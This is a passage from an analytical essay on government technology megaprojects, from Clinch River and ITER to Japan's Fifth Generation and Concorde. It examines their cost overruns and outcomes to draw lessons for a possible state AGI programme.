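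In *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology*, Cohen and Noll (1983) use this to predict that governments will rush the research, continue projects no longer worth their cost, and redefine a project's goals once commercial success looks unlikely. They find all three problems in Clinch River and the Space Shuttle. Clinch River's goals had begun to shift by the end, when energy officials proposed to borrow plutonium from the weapons stockpile and repay it with plutonium from the reactor.

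Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) extended the argument to six programmes in *The Technology Pork Barrel*. Cohen thinks only the communications satellites programme had benefits that clearly justified its cost. She considers solar cells a technical success that didn't produce much of an industry. She counts the Shuttle, Clinch River, synfuels and a supersonic airliner as failures, because the government didn't change course when it learned that they were unlikely to work.

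The theory can also explain why Congress cancelled the synfuels programme within six years. The corporation had hardly any plants under way, so few voters stood to lose a job, and Grossman reports that Cohen and Noll explain the early cancellation in much this way. But the theory is a little hard to refute if it can account for both survival and cancellation. A better test would compare many projects and check whether those with more jobs in more districts lasted longer than their results warranted. Six case studies can't provide that test or a success rate.

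Solar cells also show how much a verdict on a programme can depend on when it is made. Cohen saw no large industry in 1991, but solar power has since become one of the world's cheapest and fastest-growing sources of electricity. American research was only part of the reason, since German subsidies and Chinese factories also did much to lower the price.

Cohen and Noll's warning against building too early is also hard to reconcile with the Manhattan Project, whose managers did that. They could do so because they needed only a few bombs and were willing to pay almost any price for them. A company selling electricity would have gone bankrupt if it had made fuel the same way.

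### What energy research returned

In 2001 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed 39 federal programmes in energy efficiency and fossil fuels going back to 1978. It estimated that they had returned $40 billion on an investment of $13 billion (National Academies, *Energy Efficiency and Fossil Energy Technologies Prove Wise Investment*, 2001). The review largely avoids survivorship bias because it included programmes that achieved nothing as well as those that paid off. However, it didn't cover nuclear power, so it left out Clinch River.

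The returns were extremely uneven. Grossman cites a later article by Robert Fri, who chaired the review, which found that 0.1% of the money had produced 75% of the benefits. That means about $13 million of research, on things like refrigerators, lighting and window coatings, returned some $30 billion. The other $13 billion or so returned only about $10 billion, and more than $9 billion of it produced no economic benefit that anyone could measure. (In the 1970s, as a senior energy official, Fri had told Congress that synfuel plants could be making a million barrels a day by 1985.)

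Physics Today's *Energy Research Report* (2001) explains that the council also counted knowledge and "options for the future". By this reasoning, a few synfuel plants could have been sensible insurance against $120 oil, even though the price fell. Perry and Landsberg thought the corporation should have aimed to learn which processes worked. But a government can learn that from a few plants, so the insurance argument doesn't justify a target of 2 million barrels a day.

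The failures of the 1970s do not show that governments should never pay for demonstrations. ITIF's *Across the “Second Valley of Death”* (2017), a think tank study of 53 energy projects started between 2009 and 2011, argues that private investors fund too few of them because much of the benefit goes to other people. It recommends that the government keep sharing the cost, but also suggests that Congress consider taking some projects away from the Department of Energy.

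Defenders of federal energy research cite shale gas more often than any other success. From the late 1970s the government spent roughly $100 million on mapping shale and improving ways to drill and fracture it, and from 1980 it gave producers a tax credit. A Texan company, Mitchell Energy, made shale drilling profitable in the late 1990s after years of spending its own money. The boom that followed helped make the United States a net energy exporter in 2019, 39 years after Nixon's deadline. The government deserves part of the credit, but this was long-term research with no production target, hardly a crash programme.

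### France's reactors

France responded to the 1973 oil shock with something much closer to a crash programme. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the country would order 13 large nuclear reactors within two years, and many more followed. Nuclear power supplied about 8% of French electricity in 1973 and about 75% in 1990, when France had more than 50 reactors. In most countries, nuclear plants have had some of the worst overruns of any kind of project, so this was a remarkable achievement.

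France's nuclear programme met its technical goal and largely achieved its purpose. The country almost stopped burning oil to make electricity, though its cars still needed imported petrol. The programme's economic record is more mixed. Planners overestimated demand and built more capacity than the country needed at the time, and later reactors cost more to build than early ones, although researchers disagree about how much more.

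France avoided most of the problems that defeated the American programmes. Its engineers started from an American reactor design that already worked and built it repeatedly. The state-owned electricity company, EDF, had a near-monopoly, so the government didn't have to persuade private buyers to choose nuclear power, and EDF could recover the cost from customers who had no other supplier.

France also built a breeder reactor, Superphénix, which was more than three times as powerful as the planned Clinch River reactor and first supplied electricity in 1986. It suffered sodium leaks and long shutdowns, uranium stayed cheap, and in 1997 the government decided to close it. The French state had succeeded with a proven reactor design, but it failed with the immature breeder design despite using the same electricity company and many of the same engineers.

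## International big science from CERN to ITER

France built its reactors alone, through one national company. People who call for a "CERN for AI" want many countries to pay for one laboratory and share what it produces. Governments have tried this in several fields of science, with very mixed results. CERN is the example usually cited.

### CERN and the Large Hadron Collider

Twelve European countries founded CERN after the Second World War, when none of them could easily afford particle accelerators to match the American ones. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) came into force in September 1954. It limits the laboratory to pure research, rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. Each member state has one vote in the governing council, however much it pays. The council appoints a director-general, who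 runs the laboratory and may not take instructions from any government.

CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, so they don't have to bargain over shares for each new machine. They owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs in total for 2026, according to CERN (2026). Germany pays 20.4% of this and Estonia 0.17%.

CERN also saves money by reusing older machines and tunnels. Its first large accelerator, which started up in 1959, still supplies protons to newer machines. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sits in a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN dug for an earlier collider.

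CERN's council approved the LHC in 1994. When it settled the budget two years later, it also cut CERN's funding by 900 million francs, which left nothing in reserve. In September 2001 managers revealed that costs had risen 850 million francs above the 2.6 billion budget. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) attributes 330 million of the increase to magnet prototypes and assembly, and 120 million to computing. The director-general replied that only 480 million of the increase belonged to the original LHC budget, which made the overrun 18%.

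*A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) reports that the cost rose from 2.8 billion francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. That is an increase of about 54% before adjusting for inflation, somewhat more than the average cost overrun for railways. Neither figure includes CERN's own staff. CERN's accounts add 2.2 billion francs for them, for a total of 6.5 billion.

In 2001 CERN's managers still planned to start the LHC in 2006. They first sent a beam around it in September 2008, but a magnet failure that month shut it down for over a year, and the first collisions came in November 2009. In July 2012 physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson, the particle they most wanted the LHC to find. The project met its technical goal and kept its original purpose, but it ran over budget and finished late.

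CERN paid for the LHC's overrun largely by running its older accelerators less, cutting research on future machines and spreading its payments over more years (*Recipe for LHC Success*, Physics Today, 2002). It also shed about 800 permanent staff during construction (Canelli, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, 2026). No figure for the LHC's cost includes the experiments that other physicists gave up.

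In May 2026 CERN's council chose the FCC-ee, an electron–positron collider, as its preferred next machine. It would need a new 91-kilometre tunnel, cost about €16 billion and start in the mid-to-late 2040s, according to heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026). The council plans to decide in 2028 whether to build it. *Regrouping for success* (Fountas, 2026) counts €3 billion in a draft EU budget and €860 million in private pledges. Even with all of that money, CERN would still need about €12 billion, roughly nine years of its members' total contributions. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports that Germany has expressed doubts that the project is affordable. The council may have protected the LHC once construction began, but it can't make governments pay for the FCC-ee.

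### The Superconducting Super Collider

In the 1980s the United States began planning the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, with a ring 87 kilometres around and almost three times the LHC's energy. In *Federal Research*, Rezendes (1993) told Congress on behalf of GAO how the estimates had grown.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
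| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| June 1993 | more than $11 billion | about 2003 |

These estimates include expected inflation, so delay alone would have raised them. The Department of Energy had also left $1.2 billion out of the 1991 figure, including $543 million for the detectors that would record the collisions. President Clinton's plan to spend less each year and finish three years later added at least another $1.6 billion. The laboratory calculated that with only $550 million a year in federal money it would never finish, because overheads and inflation would eventually use up most of the budget.

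Some of the SSC's trouble was technical. Engineers at HERA, a German collider, had shown that industry could produce superconducting magnets. They credited central control of all decisions about the magnets, clear specifications and testing of every magnet. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found that the SSC's managers had asked companies for bids before building or testing a current prototype.

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and finished less than 20% of the work. The Department of Energy had counted on $1.7 billion from other countries, but by the end of 1992 it had received about $15 million. Riordan thinks this shortfall was predictable because the Reagan administration had launched the collider to restore American leadership in particle physics, so other countries could join only as junior partners.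 In early 1993 Clinton's energy secretary drafted a letter asking Japan for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that Japan might think the collider mattered more to Washington than Japanese aid to Russia, and nobody sent the letter.

Riordan concludes that the SSC was too large and expensive for one nation. That can't be literally true, because the United States had paid for Apollo, which cost many times more. The collider seems instead to have cost more than a few thousand physicists could persuade Congress to spend. Riordan also estimates that building at a new site, instead of beside Fermilab, near Chicago, added about $2 billion. Without that, the project would still have cost about $9 billion, far above the 1987 estimate.

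Canelli, a particle physicist, thinks the two colliders were the same kind of bet and that Europe was simply more willing to finish its own. But Europe was more willing partly because the projects were overseen differently. Congress voted on the SSC's money every year and could question its director under oath, whereas CERN's managers answered to a council of member states that usually worked by consensus. The LHC also already had a tunnel and an experienced staff, and its cost overrun was much smaller.

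### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985, but the partners took another 21 years to agree on a design, a site and a treaty. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the treaty in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016.

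| Plan | Start of operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | first plasma in 2016 | about €5 billion |
| 2010 | first plasma in 2019, later 2020 | about €13 billion |
| 2016 | first plasma in December 2025 | about €18 billion, with €4 billion more requested |
| 2024 | research from 2034 | €5 billion more, with no total given |

The 2016 figures come from a news report that Energy Bulletin republished, and the 2024 ones from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

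The last two dates in the table describe different events. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the first plasma of 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test, while ITER should be much more complete when research starts in 2034. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs for full fusion power, have slipped by only four years, from 2035 to 2039. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* quotes ITER's director, Pietro Barabaschi, calling the abandoned first plasma "really rather symbolic". He has a point, but first plasma had been ITER's main public milestone for years.

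Nobody can say exactly what ITER will cost. Its members contribute mostly in kind, by supplying parts and buildings, and these have no common price because each member pays its own suppliers and keeps its own accounts. Nuclear Engineering International gives Europe's share of construction as 45.6% and the other six members' as 9.1% each. The European Court of Auditors has put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power*). If every member's share cost as much per percentage point, the total would be about €57 billion. This estimate is rough because costs differ between countries and Europe's figure may cover more than construction.

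Assembly is now going well. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that workers had installed seven of the reactor's nine main modules by late November 2026 and expected to install the other two by mid-2027. The sixth went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). It was early only by a recent schedule, but this is the best evidence so far that ITER's management has improved.

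### Why seven partners cost more, and why they accept it

Some of ITER's problems would have troubled a single country too. The reactor is nearly ten times the volume and weight of the largest existing machine of its type, according to ITER (2024), and the pandemic closed some of its factories. Günter (2024), in *The implications of the new ITER schedule*, reports that Barabaschi also blamed poor quality and over-optimistic planning.

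Contributions in kind made these problems harder to manage. Six members produced superconducting material for the magnets, although fewer suppliers could have done it. Factories in South Korea and Europe made sections of the same vacuum vessel, and ITER had to have some repaired because they didn't fit together properly. The director couldn't simply replace a bad supplier, because the supplier's contract was with a member's own agency. For years ITER also had no central reserve for design changes, so the members had to argue about who would pay for them.

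A project that needs a part from every member also has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose each of seven members is equally likely to deliver on time, one year late or two years late, independently of the others. Each member is one year late on average, but the chance that none is two years late is (2/3)⁷, or about 6%, so the project is 1.94 years late on average.

ITER's members share the intellectual property that the project generates, so each can use knowledge that the others paid for. But a company can't learn to weld a vacuum vessel from drawings alone, so a government that wants its own fusion industry will want its own companies to make some of the difficult parts. This encourages members to divide the work inefficiently, and the added cost is hard to separate from the cost of building something so new.

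Each member can still benefit from this arrangement. Suppose one country could build the reactor alone for €10 billion, and sharing the work doubles the cost to €20 billion. Europe would pay about €9.1 billion and each of the other six members about €1.8 billion. All seven would get the results for less than the cost of building the reactor alone.

A partnership is also harder to cancel. Since 2017 the ITER agreement has allowed any member except Europe, the host, to withdraw, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, so leaving during construction would save it little. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. Being hard to cancel protects a project when one parliament temporarily turns against it, whether the project is good or bad.

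### The Human Genome Project

The United States launched the Human Genome Project in 1990, planning to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China joined. They divided the genome by chromosome and region, so a laboratory that fell behind didn't stop the others. From 1996 they agreed to publish new sequences within about a day.

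In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for at most $300 million. The publicly funded Human Genome Project moved up its deadlines, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, greatly increased its funding. The two sides announced rough drafts together in June 2000. In April 2003 the public project declared the work complete, two years early and slightly under budget.

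Few large projects do as well on cost and schedule as the Human Genome Project did, though it left about 8% of the genome unread, and other researchers finished the sequence only in 2022. Sequencing machines became much faster during the project, which helped everybody. Celera's low price is a poor measure of what a company could have done alone, because Celera used the public data in its own assembly. The medical benefits came more slowly than some of the project's leaders had suggested, but biologists now use the sequence routinely.

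Competition from Celera clearly changed the schedule of the public Human Genome Project. The project still had a purpose, because its laboratories gave their data away while Celera planned to sell access.

### The International Space Station

In 1984 Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade. NASA expected it to cost about $8 billion. By 1993 the agency had spent more than that on repeated redesigns without launching anything, and in June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the station. The next day the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider.

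The station already had Canadian, European and Japanese partners, and later that year the Clinton administration brought in Russia as well. This gave the project the new purpose of keeping Russian rocket engineers in peaceful work. Russia also delayed the station, because its government didn't pay the builders of the crew's living quarters on time. The module arrived in July 2000, about two years late, and the other partners had to wait. But after the loss of Columbia grounded the Shuttle in 2003, Russian capsules kept the station crewed.

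Astronauts have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, so it met its technical goal, though about six years late. By 1998 the estimate for building and operating it had reached $96 billion. That estimate covers far more than the original $8 billion one did, but the station was well over budget on any reasonable comparison.

### What separates the projects

| Project | Governance | Maturity of the design | Division of the work | Commercial rival |
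|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | One laboratory under a council | Extension of earlier machines | Mostly central, some parts from outside | None |
| SSC | One government, with annual votes | Familiar principle, unproven magnets, new site | Mostly central | None |
| ITER | Seven members with their own agencies | Far larger than any earlier machine | Parts that must fit together exactly | Fusion companies, but only recently |
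| Human Genome Project | Loose coordination by the main funders | Working method that kept improving | Many nearly independent pieces | Celera, from 1998 |
| Space station | NASA in the lead | Several complete redesigns | Large modules with agreed connections | None |

Maturity has the broadest support of the four. The LHC and the genome project started from methods that worked, while ITER, the SSC and the station had to solve basic design problems after governments had committed to them. The record of France's reactors fits this pattern. But these are only five projects, and knowing how they ended makes it easy to overrate how mature the successful ones looked at the start.

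The evidence that a treaty protects a project from cancellation comes mainly from comparing the Large Hadron Collider with the Superconducting Super Collider, but the two also differed in size, site and management. The space station offers some support, because foreign commitments gave Congress a reason to keep it, but it was nearly cancelled when it already had three partners.

In-kind contributions delayed both ITER and the station. The LHC also used parts from non-members but fared much better, probably because one laboratory stayed in charge and did most of the work. Nobody knows how much partnership adds to the total cost, because no country has built a machine like ITER on its own.

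Among these projects, only the genome project had a serious commercial rival for most of its work, so it is the only real evidence that a public project can speed up and keep pace with a company. It was also the only one whose work divided into nearly independent pieces. ITER may soon become the second to face commercial competition. The European Commission wants rules and finance for companies to build commercial fusion plants in place by 2034, when ITER should begin its research.

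CERN's fame is itself a product of survivorship bias. People who propose a CERN for some new field seldom mention the similar organisation that several European governments set up in the 1960s to build a satellite launcher, Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, but the organisation had no central manager strong enough to make them work together. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments abandoned it in 1973. They then gave France the lead on a new rocket, Ariane, which became a commercial success.

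A shared AI laboratory could avoid ITER's worst problem if its members paid in cash and let one director buy the chips, though governments asked to contribute billions would probably want data centres on their own soil. CERN's openness and slow pace would be harder to copy. Its members agreed to publish everything and do no military work, which helped them trust one another, but the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium would depend on secrecy. CERN could also take 15 years from approving the LHC to its first collisions because nobody else was about to build one.

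## Earlier state programmes to build advanced computers and AI

Government attempts to build advanced computers are the closest in subject to a state AGI project. Unlike CERN with the LHC, these governments had to work quickly, because companies were selling better ordinary computers every year.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented plans for a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. MITI counted four earlier generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips, and intended this to be the fifth. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, describes the aim as machines that would understand spoken instructions, emulate human reasoning and explain their conclusions.

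The researchers chose logic programming. A program in Prolog, the language they started with, is a list of facts and rules. For example, it might contain the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Carl's grandparents, the computer searches for a chain of facts and rules that leads to Anna. Each step is one logical inference. A hard question may have a huge number of possible chains, so many processors could in principle share the search. The target was about a thousand processors making between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, according to project researcher Koichi Furukawa's summary, reproduced in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

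MITI spent about ¥54 billion on the Fifth Generation project over 11 years, or $417 million at the exchange rate in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). A new institute, ICOT, ran the work. It produced five models of parallel inference machine, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Furukawa's figures imply roughly 200,000 inferences a second for each processor, so 512 processors at full speed would have reached about 100 million a second, the bottom of the target range.

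ICOT therefore came fairly close to building the hardware it had promised, but the industry had changed by then. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, date a clear shift from specialised to general-purpose hardware to 1985, and think ICOT was not flexible enough to follow it. Makers of ordinary chips could spread their design costs over far more customers. Furukawa reports that the speed of ICOT's individual processors quadrupled every three years. If ordinary processors improved at that rate, a specialised machine that started ten times as fast would lose its lead in about five years unless its designers kept replacing it. Much of ICOT's software also needed ICOT's machines, so after the project ended the institute planned two more years of work to move it to ordinary computers.

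ICOT had chances to change course. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that managers planned each of the three stages only at the end of the one before. They replaced Prolog with a language better suited to parallel machines, but they stayed with logic programming and special hardware throughout.

The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, whose work had influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, thought it had met its technical goals without showing that logic programming was better than the alternatives. In his *Report* (1992) he partly blamed the applications for this, because ICOT, the project's research institute, had developed them in an artificial setting rather than with people who needed them. A harsher New York Times story from the same month, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not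 produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the goal was basic research for the international community and never industrial competitiveness. Garvey likewise points out that the project planned no commercial products, although American experts portrayed it as an economic threat. This fairly answers complaints about sales. But ICOT's machines also fell far short of understanding speech and reasoning like people, the abilities that had made people outside Japan afraid of them.

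### Strategic Computing

Fear of Japan helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win money from Congress for a rival programme. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put its cost between 1983 and 1993 at $1,000,417,775.68. Its goal was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. Robert Kahn, who started it, pictured the programme as a pyramid with chips near the bottom, then new computer designs, then AI software, each layer depending on those below. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products, so the plan promised three military demonstrations.

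| Demonstration | Service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle that drives itself | Army | Cancelled; computer vision was not good enough |
| An electronic assistant for pilots | Air Force | Cancelled after producing some useful components |
| Software for managing battles | Navy | Two working systems for planning and analysis |

The navy's programs were expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. DARPA had wanted a general-purpose expert system that people could adapt to any subject, but only custom-built ones worked. Speech recognition and language processing did better, meeting or exceeding the 1983 goals. Roland and Shiman also repeat, without giving a calculation, a claim that one logistics program, DART, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI.

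As the AI software fell behind, DARPA put more effort into massively parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. These worked but were very hard to program for most tasks. About 90% of the machines sold by the best-known manufacturer, Thinking Machines, went to federal agencies or defence contractors, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the book by John Alic. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. By then DARPA had quietly replaced its goal of machine intelligence with faster scientific computing.

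Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection", because its parts never came together. DARPA had seven directors in those ten years, including an acting one, and managers tried at least eight ways of running the programme. But the book's evidence points at least as much to missing parts as to poor coordination. No manager could have connected the army's vehicle to a vision system that didn't work. Roland and Shiman come close to this view when they compare the programme with Apollo, whose engineers had all the components in hand or within reach.

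They still think DARPA spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes do, and Alic considers it misleading to call the programme a failure. Both judgements are reasonable if the programme is seen as a collection of research projects, though Congress had paid for something more ambitious.

Strategic Computing also shows how failures disappear from view. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's directors never mention it when they list the agency's successes for Congress. DARPA commissioned their book but later withdrew its funding, because an official feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail. At that rate, an agency that starts 20 independent projects still has a 96% chance of at least one success to report to Congress.

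### Alvey and the Human Brain Project

Ray cites a count of some 20 other national programmes that followed Japan's announcement. Britain's was the Alvey programme, in which companies and universities shared research from 1984 to 1990. Ray, who helped to evaluate it, reports that it met its research targets and built lasting links between industry and universities. It was supposed to make British companies more competitive, but they lost market share while it ran, and major firms came under foreign ownership. The promised revival didn't happen, though the companies might have done even worse without Alvey.

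The Human Brain Project began in 2013, long after the others, with an even bolder promise. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. The European Union chose the project as one of two scientific flagships. At the time, biologists had a complete wiring diagram for only one animal, a worm with 302 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

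In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission about the Human Brain Project, and hundreds more signed later. They objected to the project's narrow approach and to its management, which had just dropped much of the research on cognition from the core programme. They threatened a boycott. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015. The project then replaced its small executive board, which included Markram, and shifted its focus to building databases and computing tools for other researchers.

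The project ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million of the planned €1 billion. Its scientists had produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a shared research platform called EBRAINS and thousands of papers, but they had not simulated a human brain. The protest probably led to the money being better spent. It was possible because the project was public and most European neuroscientists worked outside it. Neither condition would hold for a secret AGI project that had hired most of the experts.

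### The chip consortium and the ARPANET

Western governments copied Japan in the 1980s largely because an earlier Japanese programme had succeeded. From 1976 to 1980 MITI brought five competing companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, into a consortium to develop methods for making much denser chips. The programme cost about ¥70 billion, and the government paid around 40% of it. In the 1980s Japanese companies came to make most of the world's memory chips.

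Ray thinks Western observers overestimated such schemes. MITI's record was mixed, and its software projects had gone much worse than its hardware ones. It is also debatable how much the consortium contributed to the companies' rise, since they were investing heavily anyway. Governments that set up their own versions were therefore reasoning from a famous success, much as people do now with the Manhattan Project.

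The chip consortium also had an easier task than ICOT. Japanese companies were catching up with IBM and other American firms, so they knew roughly what they had to build. Ray argues that they lost these "signposts" once they had caught up. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, credits the Fifth Generation with spreading new knowledge among researchers, but doubts that it is a model for later projects. Among Japan's research consortia, however, those that concentrated on basic research seem to have worked best, so the lack of a leader to follow can't fully explain ICOT's troubles.

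The ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet developed, came from the same DARPA office as Strategic Computing, and Kahn worked on both. DARPA wanted to let researchers at different sites share computers. It gave a contract of about $1 million to a Massachusetts company, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which connected the first four sites in 1969. The network's main technical idea was packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks that can travel separately. A British laboratory had already tried this on a small scale.

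Users soon cared more about e-mail than about sharing computers. The network and its successors grew for decades with little public attention, until the internet became famous in the mid-1990s. Someone judging the ARPANET after ten years, which is how long Strategic Computing lasted, would have seen a useful tool for researchers and the armed forces. The ARPANET is a strong argument for patient public research, but it had neither the budget nor the urgency of a crash programme.

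### State direction, early commitment or the limits of the field

| Programme | Technical goal | Promised benefits | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Machines built, but without human-like reasoning | Trained engineers, few applications | Kept |
| Strategic Computing | Missed, though several parts worked | Some military software | Replaced by faster computing |
| Alvey | Research targets met | Competitiveness fell | Kept |
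| Human Brain Project | Missed | An atlas and shared tools | Changed to research infrastructure |
| Chip consortium | Met | Large, though the state's share is disputed | Kept |
| ARPANET | Met | Far larger than promised | Widened from sharing computers to communication |

Budgets and schedules are poor measures of how well these programmes did. A research programme can stop when its money runs out and publish whatever it has, whereas the worst IT projects run far over budget and schedule because somebody still needs the finished system.

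State direction is the weakest of the three explanations for the failures, because the successful chip consortium and ARPANET were also state projects. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that the growth of AI as a field depended largely on public money, and that most of the federal share came from DARPA and other parts of the Pentagon. Private companies that sold expert systems and special computers to run them also struggled in the late 1980s.

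Early commitment explains more, especially in Japan, where ICOT kept to its special hardware for a decade. DARPA made a smaller version of the same mistake when it bought researchers specialised AI computers just as the field was moving to ordinary workstations, but it soon corrected this. Otherwise, Strategic Computing had nearly the opposite problem. Its managers kept changing the plan, and the programme still missed its main goal.

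The limits of the field at the time best explain why the programme fell short of its goals. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also suggests that many of those goals were premature. The programme's planners wanted computers that could run ten billion instructions a second. A single modern AI chip performs around a quadrillion simple operations a second, roughly 100,000 times as many, and companies train their best models on many thousands of chips at once.

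Japan and the United States also backed the wrong method. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules people wrote. Interest in them revived in the late 1980s but faded again before Strategic Computing ended. Even if DARPA had chosen neural networks in 1983, it would have lacked the computing power and data to train anything like a modern system.

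A defender could object that these governments spent too little. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, while a programme with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would then have cost about $21 billion a year. None of the six was a crash programme, so they provide little evidence of what spending on that scale can do. But even $21 billion a year is unlikely to have given DARPA the chips of the 2020s.

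### What still applies

The field's limits matter much less now. Companies already sell AI systems that follow spoken instructions, reason through problems and explain their answers, as the Fifth Generation's planners had hoped. A state project could therefore start from methods that work, as the chip consortium did. Methods for making very capable systems safe are still immature, so a project with that aim would have less to build on.

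A crash programme for AGI would still risk committing too early. It would have to order chips and data centres years ahead, and equipment designed around today's models might suit later ones badly, whereas the Genesis Mission can spread its risk over hundreds of small projects. A crash programme would also face much stronger commercial competition than the kind that overtook ICOT. Buying standard chips and keeping the software portable would avoid ICOT's particular mistake, but the project would still have to keep up with companies that release new models every few months.

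The remaining risks of state direction are mostly that a programme will lose funding or political support before it finishes. When automatic budget cuts took effect in 1986, President Reagan exempted his missile defence programme, so more of the cuts fell on programmes like Strategic Computing. An AGI project with the president's personal backing might be exempt from such cuts, at least until the next president takes office.

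The chip consortium, the best precedent of the six, was an effort to catch up. It is therefore more encouraging for a country that wants to match the leading AI companies than for the United States, where most of those companies are based.

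## Prestige projects and the claim that spillovers repay them

When an expensive project disappoints, its defenders often cite spillovers, which are benefits to people or industries outside the project's stated purpose. This argument is especially common for prestige projects, which governments start partly to show what their country can do.

### Concorde

On 29 November 1962 Britain and France agreed to develop a supersonic airliner together and share the cost equally. They expected development to cost £150–170 million. Hansard (1974), the official record of the British Parliament, gives the later estimates.

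| Date of estimate | In prices of the time | In 1962 prices | Real increase over £160 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million | 56% |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million | 199% |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million | 227% |
| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million | 259% |

The estimate in Hansard (1975) was £1,096 million, slightly lower in real terms. Concorde's real overrun of about 250% is worse than the average for nuclear waste storage, the worst of the 25 project types in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book. In Hansard (1969), the technology minister, Tony Benn, blamed the real increase partly on design changes and partly on planners who had underestimated the time and effort required. Concorde was also late. In 1962 The Engineer reported that it should fly in 1966 and be ready for service in 1970, but it first flew in 1969 and carried its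 first paying passengers in 1976.

Sales were even further from the forecast. The manufacturers had hoped to sell about 350 aircraft, but only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. That is a shortfall of 96%, slightly worse than the Space Shuttle's. An official answer quoted in Hansard (1969) had predicted commercial success if the price was right and Concorde kept its lead over Boeing's supersonic airliner. Concorde kept its lead because Congress stopped funding Boeing's aircraft in 1971, but airlines still didn't want it. It burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise.

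Concorde met its technical goal and carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound until 2003. But neither the British nor the French government would have approved it in 1962 as a commercial investment if it had known the real costs and sales.

Britain's new Labour government tried to cancel Concorde in 1964, but its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages. According to San José State University, the 1962 agreement did not limit costs or provide for review or cancellation, and the British Treasury had never appraised the project. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, saw Concorde as a symbol of national independence, and the project also supported the aircraft industry around Toulouse. By the 1970s both governments had spent hundreds of millions of pounds, and thousands of workers depended on the project. Many of the British workers lived in Bristol, where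 Benn had his constituency.

Airbus, the European manufacturer that now rivals Boeing, would probably have existed without Concorde, though perhaps a little later. Concorde's defenders argue that it prepared the way for Airbus, and they are partly right. French engineers gained experience running a large international project, and Concorde had electrical flight controls long before Airbus made a digital version standard on its airliners. But Germany, one of the two countries that launched Airbus, had no part in Concorde, and the British government, which paid for half of Concorde, pulled out of Airbus in 1969. The first Airbus was also a very different product, a subsonic airliner that was cheap to run, and it flew in 1972, before Concorde had carried a paying passenger.

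### How a real spillover can leave a loss

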